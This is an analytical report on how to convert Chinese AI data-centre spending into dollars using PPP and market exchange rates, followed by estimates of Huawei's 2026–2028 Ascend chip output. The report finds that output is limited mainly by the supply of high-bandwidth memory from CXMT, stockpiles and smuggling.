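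Purchasing power parity (PPP) compares the prices of the same goods in different countries. Yicai's *Is the Renminbi Really Undervalued?* (2026) uses the example of a Big Mac, which cost 25.50 yuan in China and about $5.80 in the United States in January 2026. The PPP rate for Big Macs was therefore 25.50 ÷ 5.80 = 4.40 yuan to the dollar, while the market rate was about 7.0. The World Bank makes the same comparison for a large basket of goods and services. For its 2021 survey, Chinese statisticians collected prices for more than 1,000 items from about 16,000 outlets.

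The two conversions have the same form:

dollars at the market rate = yuan ÷ market exchange rate

dollars at PPP = yuan ÷ PPP rate

where

PPP rate = price of the basket in China, in yuan ÷ price of the same basket in the United States, in dollars

The 2021 survey gave a PPP rate of 3.99 yuan to the dollar. Because full surveys are years apart, the World Bank updates the rate in between with each country's GDP deflator, an index of the prices of everything the economy produces, as World Bank's *WDI Quarterly Update* (2026) explains:

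PPP rate in 2025 = PPP rate in 2021 × (growth of Chinese price index ÷ growth of American price index)

The result for 2025 was 3.40, according to HistorySaid's *China Average PPP Conversion Factor 1990-2025*, which republishes the series. Figures from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) match this. Yicai used them to calculate that China's price level in 2025 was 0.476 of the American level. Multiplying that by the year's average market rate of 7.14 gives 3.40. The fall from 3.99 means Chinese prices dropped 15% relative to American prices in four years. There is no rate for 2026 yet, so the calculations below use 3.40. At the recent pace of decline, the 2026 rate would be about 3.3.

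A PPP rate well below the market rate doesn't prove that a currency is undervalued. Factory workers in rich countries produce more per hour, so their employers can pay them more. Barbers and builders there also earn more, or they would change jobs, even though they may work no faster than those elsewhere. Haircuts and houses therefore cost more in rich countries, which economists call the Balassa–Samuelson effect. Yicai found that China's price level is about what its income would predict. IMF research does put the yuan's undervaluation at 15% to 16%, but the IMF's currency models alone gave 6%, and staff added the rest based on their judgement. Correcting for an undervaluation of 15% to 16% would raise the value of 100 billion yuan from $14.9 billion to between $17 billion and $18 billion, still far below the PPP figure.

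The PPP rate is uncertain. The World Bank first published a rate of 4.2 for 2017 and now gives 4.0. Chen, Yu and Guo (2025), in *Re-estimating the RMB’s Purchasing Power Parity*, suggest that the World Bank may overstate Chinese prices. Their earlier research found that the average person in China consumes up to half as much as the average American, while World Bank data put the figure at about one sixth. If they are right, the true PPP rate is below 3.40 and Chinese spending is worth more at PPP. The statisticians who ran the Chinese survey worry more about the opposite error. The National Statistical Society of China's *The World Bank Released Results of International Comparison Program 2021* (2024) warns that low prices for construction and services make developing economies look much larger at PPP, and that differences in product quality can distort the comparison.

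### Why chips need a different rate from buildings

An economy-wide PPP rate works reasonably well for wages and construction, because Chinese companies hire workers and builders at Chinese prices. It works badly for chips, because Nvidia sets its prices in dollars and China's lower local prices don't reduce what a buyer in Beijing pays. At the market rate, a $40,000 chip costs the buyer about 268,000 yuan. Converting that amount back to dollars at PPP gives $79,000, nearly twice what the seller received.

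The World Bank's *ICP 2021* also lists separate PPP rates for different kinds of spending. The last column divides each rate by the 2021 market rate of about 6.46 to give the Chinese price as a fraction of the American one.

| Category, 2021 | Yuan per dollar | Chinese price ÷ American price |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Individual consumption | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| Whole economy | 4.0 | 0.6 |
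| Machinery and equipment | 9.9 | 1.5 |

A building in China costs less than a third as much as a similar one in the United States, while similar machinery costs about 50% more there. Part of the difference in construction costs is due to high American prices. Construction is more expensive in North America than in any other region, at nearly three times the world average, according to the price-level data in the World Bank's *ICP 2021*.

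Every survey since 2005 has found that machinery costs more in China, even though it is the world's largest manufacturing country. *Estimating China's Defense Spending* (Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham, 2024) explains that many Chinese factories depend on imported machine tools, robots and components. Tariffs, trade restrictions, delivery, installation and the time needed to learn to use new equipment all add to the price. A Chinese substitute can be even more expensive at first, because its developer has to recover the cost of research and failed designs from a small number of sales.

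All of this applies to AI chips, and export controls make it worse. But the machinery rate is an average over many kinds of equipment. China makes transformers and cooling systems in large quantities for its own market, so they are probably cheaper there. Applying 9.9 to everything in a data centre except the building would therefore be a mistake.

### The dispute over China's military budget

Defence analysts have argued for years about which rate to use when converting China's military spending to dollars. Early in that debate, the think-tank report "Defending Defense" used PPP to suggest that China's core military budget might approach $300 billion. The National Interest's *Defending Defense's Dubious Data* objected that, by the report's own account, no single study had reached that figure.

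Supporters of PPP point out that China pays its soldiers and shipyard workers Chinese wages. A blog post quoted in Acquisition Talk's *The debate over how Chinese military expenditures should be normalized to dollars* (2019) argues that Chinese defence spending is twice as large at PPP as at market exchange rates, because cheaper labour and intermediate goods make weapons less expensive to buy and maintain. Defense One's *China's Defense Spending Is Larger Than It Looks* (2020) also argues that PPP gives a better picture, and says that several studies have validated its use.

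Acquisition Talk's *Who spends more?* (2021) describes an exchange between Bill Greenwalt, who favoured PPP and had suggested that China might already outspend the United States, and Lawrence Korb, a former assistant secretary of defence, who wanted to use market rates. Korb added that the Soviet Union had also outspent the United States in theory but lost the Cold War. That is a fair warning about military budgets, but it doesn't help in choosing a rate.

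The best answer so far is to convert each part of the budget separately. Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham's *APPENDIX* (2024) does this for China's official 2024 budget:

| Part of the budget | Billion yuan | Rate chosen (yuan per $) | $ billion at that rate | $ billion at the market rate (7.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 494 | 3.30 | 150 | 69 |
| Operations and training | 554 | 5.03 | 110 | 77 |
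| Equipment | 621 | 9.92 | 63 | 86 |
| Total | 1,670 | – | 323 | 232 |

The total is 39% higher than at the market rate. Converting the whole budget at the economy-wide PPP rate of 3.99 would have given $419 billion, 80% more than at the market rate.

The result of a PPP conversion depends heavily on the prices chosen, as the rate for personnel shows. Fravel and colleagues compared the monthly pay of a junior American sergeant, about $2,730, with the 7,300 yuan earned by a Chinese soldier of equivalent rank. This gives a rate of 2.7 yuan per dollar, which they averaged with the World Bank's rate for individual consumption. The economist Peter Robertson had estimated a military wage rate of only 1.2 in 2019, using indirect measures instead of actual military pay. At 1.2, the personnel budget alone would be worth $412 billion, more than the entire budget in the table. Rates based on actual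 pay are also uncertain, because PPP is supposed to compare similar things, and American sergeants do work that officers do in China and often serve much longer than Chinese conscripts.

After adding spending outside the official budget, such as the paramilitary police and veterans' payments, Fravel and colleagues estimate China's military spending at $474 billion. This is 36% of comparable American spending and well below the $700 billion that a US senator had claimed. They also checked the senator's claim against China's forces, which have fewer modern aircraft, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers than $700 billion a year should buy.

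Fravel, Gilboy and Heginbotham's weakest choice in *China's Defense Spending* (2024) is the rate for equipment. A rate of 9.92 makes sense for a fighter with imported engines, but less so for a warship that a Chinese yard builds from Chinese steel. They accept that the market rate "may be the best choice" because it better reflects the cost of advanced weapons. If the market rate were used only for equipment, the official budget would come to about $346 billion.

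The same method suits AI spending, but the result should be closer to the market-rate figure than it is for military spending. Equipment makes up 37% of China's official military budget, while chips, servers, networking, power and cooling make up about 90% of the cost of a data centre, so much less of the money goes on wages and construction, where Chinese prices are lowest.

### Converting a 100 billion yuan budget

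Suppose a Chinese company spends 100 billion yuan on AI data centres, and 60% of it goes on chips, a share within the range that Goldman Sachs gives for foreign chips. The market exchange rate is 6.705 yuan per dollar, and the economy-wide PPP rate for 2025 is 3.40.

| Conversion, $ billion | Chips (60 billion yuan) | Everything else (40 billion yuan) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market rate for everything | 8.9 | 6.0 | 14.9 |
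| PPP for everything | 17.6 | 11.8 | 29.4 |
| Market rate for chips, PPP for the rest | 8.9 | 11.8 | 20.7 |

The mixed figure of $20.7 billion is more reasonable than $29.4 billion, but still probably too high, because most of the 40 billion yuan would go on equipment. In Bernstein's breakdown of an American data centre, the building, land and other costs make up only about 15% of spending excluding the AI chips. If the same is true in China, the company would spend 6 billion yuan on building and 34 billion on other equipment. The building spending is worth $3.2 billion at the World Bank's construction rate of 1.9. The equipment spending is worth $5.1 billion at the market rate, or $3.4 billion at the machinery rate of 9.9. Including the AI chips, the total is $15.5 billion to $17.2 billion, not much more than at the market rate.

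This calculation also has weaknesses, since it combines category rates from 2021 with a market rate from 2026, and its machinery rate probably undervalues the electrical equipment that China makes cheaply. If all the non-chip equipment were as cheap as the economy-wide PPP rate implies, the total would be about $22 billion. Even then, the total would approach $29 billion only if the chips themselves were converted at an implausible rate.

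Exchange rates also affect comparisons over time. At the 2025 average of 7.14 yuan to the dollar, the same budget would have been worth $14.0 billion. A company that kept its yuan spending constant would therefore seem to have increased it by 6.5% when measured in dollars. It is safer to calculate growth in yuan and convert only when comparing the two countries' levels.

### What the chip money buys

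The $8.9 billion for chips is still an amount of money, and how much compute it buys depends on which chips the company can get. Epoch AI compares the prices of Nvidia's B300 and Huawei's Ascend 950DT:

| | Nvidia B300 | Huawei Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|
| Price | about $40,000 | $20,000 (assumed) |
| 4-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | 13,500 | 2,000 |
| 4-bit speed per dollar (trillion operations/s) | 0.34 | 0.10 |
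| Memory bandwidth (terabytes/s) | 8 | 4 |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar (gigabytes/s) | 0.2 | 0.2 |

About 447,000 Ascend 950DTs cost $8.9 billion at $20,000 each. A buyer outside China could get the same 4-bit speed from 66,000 B300s for about $2.7 billion. But matching the Ascends' memory bandwidth would take about 224,000 B300s, which would cost the same $8.9 billion.

These prices can also give a PPP rate for compute, using the same formula as for Big Macs. The assumed price of a 950DT is about 134,000 yuan at the market rate, or 67 yuan per trillion operations a second. The B300 costs $2.96 for the same speed, so the rate is

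67 ÷ 2.96 ≈ 22.6 yuan to the dollar

For memory bandwidth, the same calculation gives 6.7, the market rate. Supporters of PPP are therefore right that the market rate can misrepresent what Chinese money buys. But for the arithmetic speed of Huawei's chips, the market rate overstates what that money buys, and economy-wide PPP would make the error about twice as large.

The Huawei price is the main uncertainty. Epoch AI assumes $20,000 because no authoritative price is available, and the result changes in proportion:

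| Assumed price of a 950DT | Number bought for $8.9 billion | Cost of B300s with the same 4-bit speed | Cost of B300s with the same bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 895,000 | $5.3 billion | $17.9 billion |
| $20,000 | 447,000 | $2.7 billion | $8.9 billion |
| $30,000 | 298,000 | $1.8 billion | $6.0 billion |

Huawei would have to charge less than about $5,900 to match the B300 in 4-bit speed per dollar. A large error in the assumed price would therefore not change which chip is better value for arithmetic, but even a small one would make one chip better value for bandwidth, where the two are now tied.

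Comparing the chips at 4-bit speed also favours Nvidia. If the B300 is about as fast at 8 bits as the B200 (roughly 2.5 times an H100), its speed per dollar falls from 3.4 times the 950DT's to about 2.5 times. The Ascends would then match about $3.6 billion of B300s. The 8-bit comparison is better for training, where developers still rely heavily on 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic.

The assumed Huawei price is about $40,000 per H100e. That is half what Chinese companies paid per H100e for the H20, but well above what customers elsewhere paid for an H100 in 2024. So even before turning to Huawei, Chinese buyers paid more per unit of compute than foreign buyers did, because export controls kept them from buying the best-value chips.

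Software also affects the price of useful work. Epoch AI expects the real gap to be wider than these prices suggest, because Nvidia's software is more mature and keeps its chips busier. In tests by SemiAnalysis, each GPU in an Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens a second with one inference program and 9,228 with another. This almost fivefold difference on identical hardware is larger than the difference in rated speed per dollar between the B300 and the 950DT. Price per rated operation is therefore only a rough guide to the price of a chatbot's answer. The tests used only Nvidia hardware, so they don't show how much Huawei's software reduces its own chips' performance.

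### Cheaper land, buildings and power

China has cost advantages outside the chips. According to Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers*, Moody's finds that data-centre facilities, cooling systems and related infrastructure cost significantly less per megawatt there than in the United States, and that land, construction and operating costs are also lower. Regional governments provide land, access to renewable power, infrastructure subsidies and tax incentives, and approve projects faster.

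Chinese developers also build quickly, which saves money because chips lose value while they wait for a building. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports construction of 100 megawatts in 12 months. Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate* describes a campus called Galaxy that delivered its first 120 megawatts in a year at one-fifth of the cost, apparently relative to American construction.

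Moody's concludes that these advantages only partly offset the difference in capital spending. Bernstein's cost shares help explain why. Of every $100 spent on an American data centre, about $42 goes on the facility (power and cooling equipment, the building and land), $39 on AI chips and $19 on networking and other server parts. If China could build the facility for half the price, the total would fall to $79, so each dollar would buy about 27% more. If the facility cost a fifth as much, each dollar would buy 51% more.

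But those savings assume that the chips cost the same. If a Chinese company has to buy Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, the AI chips needed for the same 4-bit speed cost 3.4 times as much:

$39 × 3.4 + $19 ≈ $150

The Chinese data centre would therefore cost about $150 for the arithmetic that an American company gets for $100, even if the land, building, power and cooling equipment were free. At 8 bits, where the price gap is smaller, it would still cost about $115. These figures understate China's costs because they ignore the extra networking and server parts that a larger number of weaker chips would need. Memory bandwidth costs the same on both chips, so with a half-price facility China would pay about $79 for what costs $100 in the United States. Cheap construction could thus help China run AI models for users, while doing little to help it train them.

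Electricity is another often-cited advantage. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, describe how China's huge expansion of power generation could help it narrow the AI gap. The price of that power matters less than its availability. A data centre with one gigawatt of servers draws about 1.3 gigawatts in total, so at an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour it would spend

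1.3 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $0.9 billion a year

on electricity if it ran continuously. Its annual capital cost, based on Epoch AI's figures, would be about $9 billion. Halving the price of electricity would save less than 5% of the combined cost. Less efficient chips would use up some of that saving, because they need more power for the same work. A shortage of electricity is more serious, since it can leave an American developer with chips and nowhere to run them.

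Some of China's cost savings are also transfers. When a city gives a company free land, the company's costs fall, but the city gives up land it could have sold or used for something else. Subsidies can explain why Chinese companies build more than their own budgets would allow, but the country as a whole still pays for what they build.

Chinese companies also face higher financing costs. Their shares trade at lower multiples of profit than those of American hyperscalers, so they must sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, according to Caixin Global's summary of the Moody's report. American companies can also borrow from a much deeper bond market. In August 2026 Alibaba planned to sell HK$80 billion ($10.2 billion) of new shares to pay for its AI strategy. Higher financing costs particularly affect chip purchases, because owners have only a few years to earn back the price.

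Moody's forecasts that American hyperscalers will spend more than $785 billion in 2026 and leading Chinese technology companies about $140 billion, according to Crowdfund Insider, a ratio of about 5.6. If Chinese facilities cost half as much as American ones and everything else cost the same, the effective ratio would be about 4.4. Converting all Chinese spending at PPP would reduce it to about 2.8, but this assumes that Chinese companies also get chips at half price.

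Forecasts of electrical capacity reflect cheap construction in China. The International Energy Agency expects Chinese data-centre capacity to grow by about 19% a year until 2030, to 67 gigawatts, and American capacity to grow by 14% a year, to 100 gigawatts. The ratio of American to Chinese capacity would fall from 1.9 to 1.5, but the gap would widen from 24 to 33 gigawatts.

### Matching the conversion to the question

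The best way to measure the burden of AI spending on an economy is to divide the spending by GDP in the same currency, which requires no exchange rate. In 2021 China's GDP was $17.81 trillion at the market rate and $28.82 trillion at PPP. Spending of 100 billion yuan was $15.5 billion at the market rate or $25.1 billion at PPP, and either way it was 0.087% of GDP. Dividing spending at the market rate by GDP at PPP would wrongly make the burden look about 40% smaller.

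Category PPP rates are in principle the best way to measure the resources that a country uses, such as labour, materials and machinery, because they compare the quantities of similar goods. A Chinese construction crew can do as much work as an American one for much less money, so converting spending at market rates would understate the Chinese crew's work. But the price of a chip is a poor measure of the resources that went into it. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 70%, a $40,000 B300 costs roughly $12,000 to produce. The gap between American and Chinese spending is therefore larger than the gap in resources used, even before any adjustment for Chinese prices.

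The market exchange rate is the right one for anything Chinese companies buy abroad, including Nvidia chips, rented servers in Malaysia and foreign chipmaking tools. The sellers want dollars, and each dollar costs a Chinese buyer 6.7 yuan.

The compute a budget buys is the money spent on chips divided by the price per chip, multiplied by each chip's performance, provided enough chips are available. The 447,000 Ascend 950DTs in the example are more than Huawei is likely to make in 2026. Epoch AI's median estimate is about 320,000, including 80,000 that depend on smuggled memory. A company with 60 billion yuan to spend on these chips could buy the whole year's output and have more than a quarter of its money left.

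## How many AI chips China can make from its own supplies

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that only about 240,000 of them will contain high-bandwidth memory (HBM) made in China. Half of the chips will have slower memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled or that smugglers brought in. A chip needs both processor dies and memory, and memory is by far the scarcer of the two in 2026, so it limits how many chips Huawei can finish.

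### From wafers to processor dies

Two Chinese companies supply most of what a domestically made AI chip needs. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, produces the processor dies, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, produces the memory. Packaging firms then join the two into a finished chip.

SMIC prints a grid of identical dies on a silicon wafer 300 millimetres across and cuts them apart. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies:

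dies per wafer ≈ (π × 150² ÷ A) − (π × 300 ÷ √(2A))

where A is the area of one die in square millimetres. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. Huawei's Ascend 910C contains two dies of about 665 square millimetres, and about 80 of these fit on a wafer.

Some of them will be faulty. If defects fall on the wafer at random, the share of dies without any, called the yield, is

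yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per unit of area. Because the area is in the exponent, large dies suffer much more than small ones. To illustrate this, Epoch AI assumes that SMIC gets a 70% yield on a 137-square-millimetre phone chip. That implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The same defect density gives the following results for Huawei's AI chips:

| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
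|---|---|---|
| Area of each die | 665 mm² | 400 mm² |
| Whole dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 18% | 35% |
| Good dies per wafer | 14 | 50 |
| Chips per wafer, at two dies each | 7 | 25 |
| H100e per wafer | about 6 | about 13 |

The Ascend 950 is weaker than the 910C, but SMIC can get about twice as much computing power from each wafer by making it. SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and the true ones may be higher, partly because designers can switch off a faulty section of a die and still sell the chip. Smaller dies would still have an advantage if so. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) describes Chinese designers using the same strategy, combining small dies with advanced packaging to get reasonable yields and large volumes.

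Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), puts SMIC's capacity for its most advanced chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The report describes the first figure as conservative. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* describes a goal of raising output fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of only 20,000. Huawei is also building its own factories, whose output is unclear.

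New wafer capacity takes a long time to turn into chips. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from the start of its wafer at SMIC to the end of packaging, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. A wafer that SMIC started in May 2026 would therefore not yield finished chips until 2027.

### Adding memory

The rest of the production model is a comparison between dies and memory:

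finished chips = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per chip) and (HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip), × packaging yield

The packaging yield is the share of assembled chips that work. For the 910C in 2026, Grunewald assumed 9.4 million good dies at two per chip, 7 million HBM stacks at eight per chip, and a packaging yield of 70%. The calculation is

dies: 9.4 million ÷ 2 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3 million chips

memory: 7 million ÷ 8 × 0.7 ≈ 600,000 chips

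Huawei could finish about 600,000 chips, and most of the dies would be left over. Using all the dies would take 37.6 million memory stacks, more than five times as many as Grunewald assumed.

Patel and colleagues expected much less memory. They forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, which they thought was enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks would supply exactly 250,000 chips, so their estimate seems to leave out packaging losses. Applying Grunewald's 70% packaging yield reduces it to 175,000 chips.

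| Assumptions | Chips the dies allow | Chips the memory allows | Output in H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald: 7 million stacks, eight per chip | 3.3 million | 613,000 | 496,000 |
| 2 million stacks, eight per chip | 3.3 million | 175,000 | 142,000 |
| 2 million stacks, four per chip | 3.3 million | 350,000 | 177,000 |

The last row is for the Ascend 950DT, which has only four stacks. A given number of stacks provides slightly more computing power in the 950DT than in the 910C, but each stack has to be larger and faster.

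Grunewald's figure of 9.4 million dies may be too high. At 14 good dies per wafer, making that many would take 56,000 wafers a month, almost all of SMIC's capacity by the higher estimate. At a 40% yield, it would take about 24,500. An overestimate would hardly matter, because the number of dies could fall by four-fifths before it limited the output of 910Cs. For the same reason, a new SMIC factory would not increase that output in this model.

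### Why HBM is hard to make

CXMT earned 10% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). DRAM is the ordinary working memory in computers and phones, and HBM is a stack of DRAM dies. CXMT can make the dies in large numbers, but it doesn't have enough equipment and experience to stack them.

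CXMT's yield on HBM3E, the type of HBM in Nvidia's Blackwell chips, is 20% to 30%, Reuters reports, while SK Hynix of South Korea gets about 70%. A gap that wide can come from small differences at each step. If all the losses occurred while joining eight layers, a 25% yield would mean that each layer succeeds 84% of the time (0.84⁸ ≈ 0.25), and a 70% yield would mean 96%. Closing the gap would give CXMT 2.8 times as much HBM from the same wafers, which is one reason its output could grow quickly.

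Epoch AI's model takes its wafer figures from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM in 2026, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches this rate in December and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. With these assumptions, it estimates Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM at 240,000 chips. If CXMT produced 30,000 wafers a month all year and there were no delay, the estimate would be nearly a million. The timing assumptions affect the estimate more than the gap in yield between CXMT and SK Hynix does.

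### Huawei's output in 2026, by source of memory

The total of 1.5 million chips is the sum of separate estimates for each source of memory. The computing power in the table is based on each chip's rated speed, which is 0.51 H100e for the Ascend 950s and 0.81 H100e for the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 379,000 |
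| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, with some smuggled | 430,000 | 348,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

XMC is a smaller Chinese memory maker. The rows add up to slightly more than Epoch AI's total of 880,000 H100e because of rounding. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips come to 23 million H100e, so Huawei makes a little under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. At the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share is at most 6%.

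Epoch AI infers that the 950PR, the largest row in the table, uses something close to LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, instead of HBM. This is partly because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor dies for HBM. The 950PR has 128 gigabytes of memory but a bandwidth of only 1.6 terabytes a second, half that of the 910C. Huawei sells it for prefill, the stage of inference in which the model reads the prompt and bandwidth matters least. Huawei reserves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which it designed for training and for writing answers.

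The figure for the 910C comes from an inventory calculation. Chinese companies acquired about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them:

Huawei's stockpile: 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks

used in 300,000 Ascend 910Bs: 300,000 × 4 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million

used in 610,000 Ascend 910Cs: 610,000 × 8 ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million

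The 0.8 in the last two lines is the packaging yield. About 2.8 million stacks remain, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Huawei also used smuggled memory in 2025, which saved enough of the stockpile for another 150,000, for a total of 430,000. The 280,000 estimate is sensitive to the packaging yield. If the yield were 70%, Huawei would already have used more of the stockpile and would get fewer chips from the rest, so the estimate would fall to 150,000.

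The estimates of smuggled HBM are even less reliable. Epoch AI looked at the monthly revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of sending HBM to China. It counted all revenue above their normal level as sales of smuggled memory, then divided that by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the amount smuggled. Epoch AI calls the result highly speculative.

Outside reports give the total some support. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026, and Tom's Hardware gives the same 750,000 for the 950PR. Huawei's expected revenue of $12 billion fits less well, because it works out to only $8,000 per chip for 1.5 million chips, while Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for a 950DT. The 950PR has cheaper memory and presumably sells for less, but Huawei may also ship fewer chips than Epoch AI estimates.

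SMIC's wafer capacity does not limit Huawei's AI chip production. The 1.07 million Ascend 950s need about 2.7 million good dies, allowing for packaging losses. At 50 good dies per wafer, Huawei needs about 4,500 wafers a month, less than a quarter of even the lower estimate of SMIC's capacity.

### Foreign parts and machines

Many of the Ascend chips in China's data centres are not strictly Chinese-made, because their dies came from TSMC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, in breach of US export controls, and got more than 2.9 million dies from them. That could have been enough for every Ascend Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. According to their report, Huawei shipped 507,000 chips in 2024, most of them 910Bs with one die each, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs with two. Allowing for packaging losses,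 these chips needed roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million dies.

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a forecast by McGuire published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that SMIC may have made few or none of the 910Bs and 910Cs. McGuire sees the slower Ascend 950 as a sign that SMIC can't make powerful chips in quantity. Patel and colleagues, by contrast, expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, far more than Huawei had memory for. The teardown that found TSMC dies in a 910C doesn't settle the question, since nobody has published a survey of many chips.

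Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million HBM stacks, and shipped 7 million of those between the announcement of the controls on 2 December 2024 and their enforcement on 31 December. Later, distributors sent HBM to China attached to processors that did not work, presumably so that buyers could remove the memory.

Huawei's output in 2026 therefore shrinks as the definition of "home-made" gets stricter:

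| What counts as home-made | Chips | H100e | Compared with Nvidia's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Huawei AI chip | 1.5 million | 880,000 | 3.8% |
| Chips with any Chinese memory | 990,000 | 500,000 | 2.2% |
| Chips with Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 | 0.5% |

The split between the last two rows depends partly on what counts as HBM. Bandwidth is a better test than the product label, and the 950PR's memory has well below the bandwidth of HBM. Huawei markets the memory in both versions of the 950 as HBM of its own design, and Tom's Hardware reports it that way. Accepting that label would put all 990,000 chips in the last row.

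A stricter definition would also exclude chips made with foreign machines, which would probably leave none. SMIC prints its dies with lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. CXMT stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024, and Patel and colleagues wrote that it could still buy leading equipment from Japan for making the vertical connections in HBM. Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. China makes more of these machines each year, and a factory that lost access to foreign parts and servicing would probably not stop at once. Chips made on machines already in China can therefore be counted as home-made when estimating supply over a few years.

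Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the computing power in China's AI chips, which would put the total for all Chinese designers at about 1.1 million H100e. But the other designers share the same supply of memory with Huawei. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and all of XMC's. If the other designers used the rest as efficiently as Huawei does, China's chips with Chinese HBM would total about 157,000 H100e.

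### Recent production news

At its annual conference in September, Huawei said it would launch its next training chip, the Ascend 960DT, in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third quarter, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is now due three quarters earlier than planned (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). A launch date is weak evidence of production volume, though. At the same conference, Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, said that the company could hardly meet demand within China and had no capacity to expand abroad, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026).

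Huawei also cut the maximum size of its next linked system from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Some experts read this as another sign of a memory shortage. It is weaker evidence than Xu's admission, because Huawei could sell the same number of chips in smaller groups, and linking so many chips is difficult anyway. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the older 910C had sold out there by late August, which is consistent with a shrinking stockpile of Samsung memory.

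More importantly, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT had begun making HBM3E in small quantities. At the end of October, Reuters reported that CXMT had sent samples to several Chinese chip designers and expected limited production within two months. The two reports are compatible if the first describes trial runs, which Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls "risk production". That article suggests that mass production could follow in 2027.

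In testing, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation, HBM3. That should be good enough for the 950DT, which needs HBM3 or better. In September, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would finish 240,000 of the chips with Chinese HBM by the end of the year. Huawei can't do that if the 950DT depends on HBM3E that CXMT starts selling only in November or December. The estimate would hold only if CXMT had been making enough ordinary HBM3 since the spring. Some of the chips will probably not be finished until 2027.

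CXMT is willing to sell HBM even though it has to discard or rework most of what it makes, which is a sign of how scarce HBM is. Foreign HBM costs several times more through unofficial channels, and four Chinese designers, including Huawei and Cambricon, have raised chip prices by 20% to 50%.

### The outlook to 2028

The stockpile should run out in 2026, so Huawei's later output depends on how much HBM CXMT can make and smugglers can bring in. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to devote 55,000 wafers a month to HBM at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make just under a million H100e in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone, eight times as much as in 2026. Nvidia would make nearly 100 million H100e in 2028, so Huawei's output would rise from about 0.5% of Nvidia's to 1%.

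The reason for the gap changes over those two years. Epoch AI splits it into the amount of usable HBM each company has and the computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Computing power per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total computing power (the product) | about 200 times | about 100 times |

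Usable HBM already accounts for yields. By 2028 CXMT will have closed much of the gap in memory, but Nvidia will have moved to chips that do far more arithmetic per gigabyte. The second row is uncertain because Nvidia hasn't settled how much memory its main chip for 2028, the Rubin Ultra, will have. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, while reports suggest anything from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte. If each chip has more memory, Nvidia would make fewer chips from the same supply.

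The same trade-off applies to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory each. If Huawei made only the 144-gigabyte version, the same memory would go into 160,000 chips instead of 240,000. When memory is the limit, a faster chip raises the national total only if it does more arithmetic per gigabyte, so doubling both the speed and the memory of each chip would leave total output unchanged.

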